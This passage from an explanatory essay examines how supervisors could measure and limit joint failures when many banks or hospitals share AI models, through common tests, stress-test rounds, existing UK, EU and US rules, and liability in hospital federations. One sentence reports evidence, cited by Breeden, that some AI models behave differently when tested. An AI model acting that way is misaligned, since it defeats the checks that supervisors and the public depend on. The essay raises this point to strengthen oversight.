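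Even a complete register can mislead, since models with different names may fail on the same cases and copies of one model may diverge after local training. The supervisor therefore also has to send the same test cases to every institution, count the shared errors, and compare that count with the one for models that members trained alone. Detecting rare joint failures requires large tests. If ten lenders' systems are tested on 1,000 cases and never all fail on the same one, the true rate of joint failure could still be about 0.3%.

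The supervisor also needs to know how quickly each institution could switch to an alternative. A timed drill is better evidence than a written plan. For example, a bank could turn off the shared model on a quiet day and measure how long its backup takes to handle the normal workload. The backup should make different errors from the shared model, and a model distilled from the shared one probably wouldn't. If 40 banks name the same vendor as their backup, that vendor must be able to serve them all at once.

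### One scenario for many systems

Supervisors could combine these measurements in a stress test that gives many institutions' systems the same scenario. For trading systems, it might work as follows:

1. The supervisor writes a scenario, such as a large bank reporting unexpected losses and its shares falling 5% in ten minutes.
2. Each institution runs the scenario through the system it really uses, disconnected from the market, and reports what the system would buy or sell and how quickly.
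3. The supervisor adds up the orders and estimates the new price.
4. The institutions run their systems again with the new price, and repeat this until the orders become small or the price collapses.

If $x_i$ is the value of shares that institution $i$ buys, with sales counted as negative, a simple measure of agreement is

$$A = \frac{\left|\sum_i x_i\right|}{\sum_i |x_i|}$$

$A$ is 1 when everyone trades in the same direction and 0 when the orders cancel out. If 16 of 20 funds each sell $10 million and the other four each buy $10 million, $A$ is 0.6. The net sales of $120 million would lower the price by 1.2% in the earlier fire-sale example.

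A high value in the first round isn't necessarily a problem, because the news may justify selling. The later rounds are more informative because they show whether the systems keep selling in response to one another's sales. A health supervisor could run a similar test by giving ten hospitals' sepsis models the same artificial records of patients with an unfamiliar virus, then checking whether any alarm still worked and whether nurses could handle the alerts.

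The redemption experiment by Anand and colleagues comes close to such a test, although it didn't include any investment firm's real system. Its two kinds of AI agent behaved so differently that a supervisor can't test one typical system and assume the rest would act the same. The supervisor also needs to run each system several times, because identical copies of a language model sometimes gave different results.

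The Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements are studying AI agents that manage portfolios in simulated markets, in a project called Project Logos. Central banks own the Bank for International Settlements.

Tests of real systems would have other weaknesses. A firm that knew the scenario could adjust its system to pass. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, has also pointed to evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*. Supervisors could partly guard against both problems by comparing test results with the orders the same system placed during a real fall in prices.

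### The tests the Treasury Committee wanted

In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority conduct AI-specific stress tests. It separately recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud companies as critical suppliers by the end of 2026. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) agreed that stress tests are valuable and described simulations of herding by AI agents, but she did not commit the Bank to a separate AI stress test.

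By late November 2026, the test the committee wanted had apparently not taken place. The Bank was finishing the first round of an exercise on private markets, whose scenario includes a fall in the value of AI companies. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, describes AI as one option for the next such exercise, with no decision made. The Bank has confirmed that its 2027 test of operational resilience will include threats from advanced AI, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). But that test concerns cyberattacks and interrupted services, so it would not show whether 20 funds' AI systems would all sell on the same news.

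### What existing rules cover

In the UK, the Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if failure or disruption of its services could threaten the financial system. Breeden writes that this could include an AI provider. The Treasury had designated no companies by April 2026 but expected to make its first decisions that year, according to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*. The regime could cover a company that combines updates for a group of banks. It is less clear whether it would apply to a model that runs without interruption but gives every bank the same wrong answer.

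DORA gives EU authorities similar powers over technology suppliers, and they published their first list of critical suppliers in November 2025. Cecchetti and colleagues, who advise the European Systemic Risk Board, write that DORA covers these suppliers only for cloud computing and doesn't address the systemic risks they create. The first claim seems to read DORA too narrowly, because its definition of technology services includes digital and data services in general. Authorities must also consider how a large operational failure at a supplier would affect financial services. But they can't designate a financial institution as critical for supplying other financial institutions, so a bank that ran the server for a federation would probably be exempt.

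The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean the large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could do. A jointly trained model that only predicts sepsis isn't general-purpose, so it falls outside this category no matter how many hospitals depend on it. Its medical use may still make it a high-risk system, which brings duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. But these duties apply to each system and don't limit how many hospitals can fail together.

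In 2011, US guidance on model risk already covered correlated errors, but only within a single bank. In SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, asked banks to validate and monitor their models, including those from vendors. They also asked each bank to assess its models together, because common data or assumptions can affect several at once. Two banks could both have followed this advice and still adopted the same model. The UK's 2023 principles on model risk also address individual banks.

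For AI in medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts a "predetermined change control plan", in which the manufacturer describes its planned changes, how it will test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The FDA's guidance allows for changes that apply everywhere and for changes adapted to one site, so a plan could in principle cover a model that learns from many hospitals. But a manufacturer has to take responsibility for every update, which suits a vendor that retrains its model on customers' data better than a group of hospitals that average parameters among themselves. The FDA's review also concerns the safety and effectiveness of the device, rather than the risk that all its users fail at around the same time.

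### The European proposals

Cecchetti and colleagues think existing financial tools are probably sufficient if authorities adjust them. They also write that similar models and dependence on a few AI providers may require fundamental changes beyond the current rules for banks. These positions are hard to reconcile, and the second position fits the two-bank example better.

The first proposal is to revise capital and liquidity requirements, which make banks hold enough of their own money to survive losses and enough cash to meet withdrawals. Supervisors could add a requirement for a bank that uses AI imprudently. But a requirement based only on a bank's own failure rate would fall when bank B adopted the shared model, which would encourage bank B to adopt it. To discourage joint failure, the requirement would have to rise with the number of other banks that run the same model.

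They also suggest wider use of circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price moves too far. A halt can interrupt a fire sale even if no one knows which models caused it. But prices can become more volatile as they approach the limit, which makes a halt more likely. The Business Times reports that the Bank of England is considering market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models.

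Another proposal is to label financial products that use AI. This would inform customers, but the labels would have to name the model to show how many funds share it. Cecchetti and colleagues also want AI providers to lose money when their systems cause harm, and institutions to show that they understand the AI they use.

All of this requires skilled staff and computers, and Cecchetti and colleagues recommend that national supervisors pool their resources. They also prefer that supervisors develop their own AI systems rather than rely on commercial ones. One reason to agree is that a supervisor's system built on the same foundation model as the banks' might overlook the same errors.

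### Reasons to hold back

Separate models are worth requiring only if the shared one isn't much better. In the two-bank example, if the shared model failed in fewer than about 4.4% of years instead of 8%, total losses would be lowest when both banks ran it. A rule that made one bank keep its older model would then increase total losses. Such a rule would also burden small members the most. The small Brazilian hospitals that gained from sharing would have to give up much of that gain or pay to maintain a second model.

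Supervision can also weaken privacy if it requires federated networks to keep updates they now often discard. An archive of updates from every hospital in a country would attract attackers. Testing models on artificial cases avoids some of this risk, but those cases may omit the unusual patients on whom the models fail.

Setting a limit on agreement is also hard. Two models that each answer 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly must agree on at least 90% of them, so a cap on overall agreement would penalize accurate models. Counting only shared errors avoids this but requires knowing the correct answers. A hospital eventually learns which patients had sepsis, but nobody can say for certain whether a fund was right to sell during a crash.

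The danger may also be small for now. Business Quarter reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee considers the use of AI agents in systemically important functions limited so far. Cecchetti and colleagues acknowledge that authorities never matched high-frequency traders' technology and that this had no apparent systemic consequences, but they expect AI to be different because it is used much more widely. These objections are stronger against limits on sharing than against a register or an occasional common test, which would cost much less and show whether stricter rules are needed.

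### Who answers for the harm

Suppose a patient at the seventh hospital dies of sepsis after the shared model fails to raise an alarm, partly because the second hospital had mislabelled its surgical patients. The seventh hospital chose to rely on the model, the second supplied the faulty updates, and the network's operator included them in the average.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* examines a simpler case, in which a model passes from its developer through other companies to a user. Developers know the model's limitations and users know what they will use it for, but nobody has all the relevant information. The paper proposes that the regulated user remain primarily responsible, while others share responsibility according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. In a federation, every hospital is both a developer and a user, so each would have some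 responsibility for patients treated at other hospitals.

Even with complete records, it can be hard to establish whether one institution's error contributed to a harm. When three of the ten hospitals had miscoded their patients, the parameter for recent surgery settled at 0.26 instead of 0.50. Suppose this patient's alarm needed a value of at least 0.40. If any one of the three had kept correct records, the value would have been 0.34 and the alarm still would not have sounded. Each of the three could truthfully claim that its own mistake made no difference. Courts have ways to deal with harm that has several causes, but these vary between countries.

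*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes that responsibility for a machine's failure also usually depends on whether someone could have foreseen the harm and what precautions they took. The second hospital might argue that it couldn't have known a coding error would affect patients elsewhere. This defence would be weaker if the network had warned its members that such errors spread.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may make it easier for an injured person to claim compensation. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and lets the injured person claim the full amount from any one of several liable parties. Its definition of a manufacturer includes someone who develops a product for their own use, so members of a federation might qualify, but courts have not decided this yet.

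Members can settle some of these questions by contract before they start training. They could agree on who must report errors in the data, who can suspend the model, how long to keep records of updates, and how to divide any compensation. Insurance could cover part of the cost, but Cecchetti and colleagues warn that it could concentrate AI risks in insurers. If all ten hospitals bought cover from the same insurer, one failure of the shared model could lead them all to claim at once.
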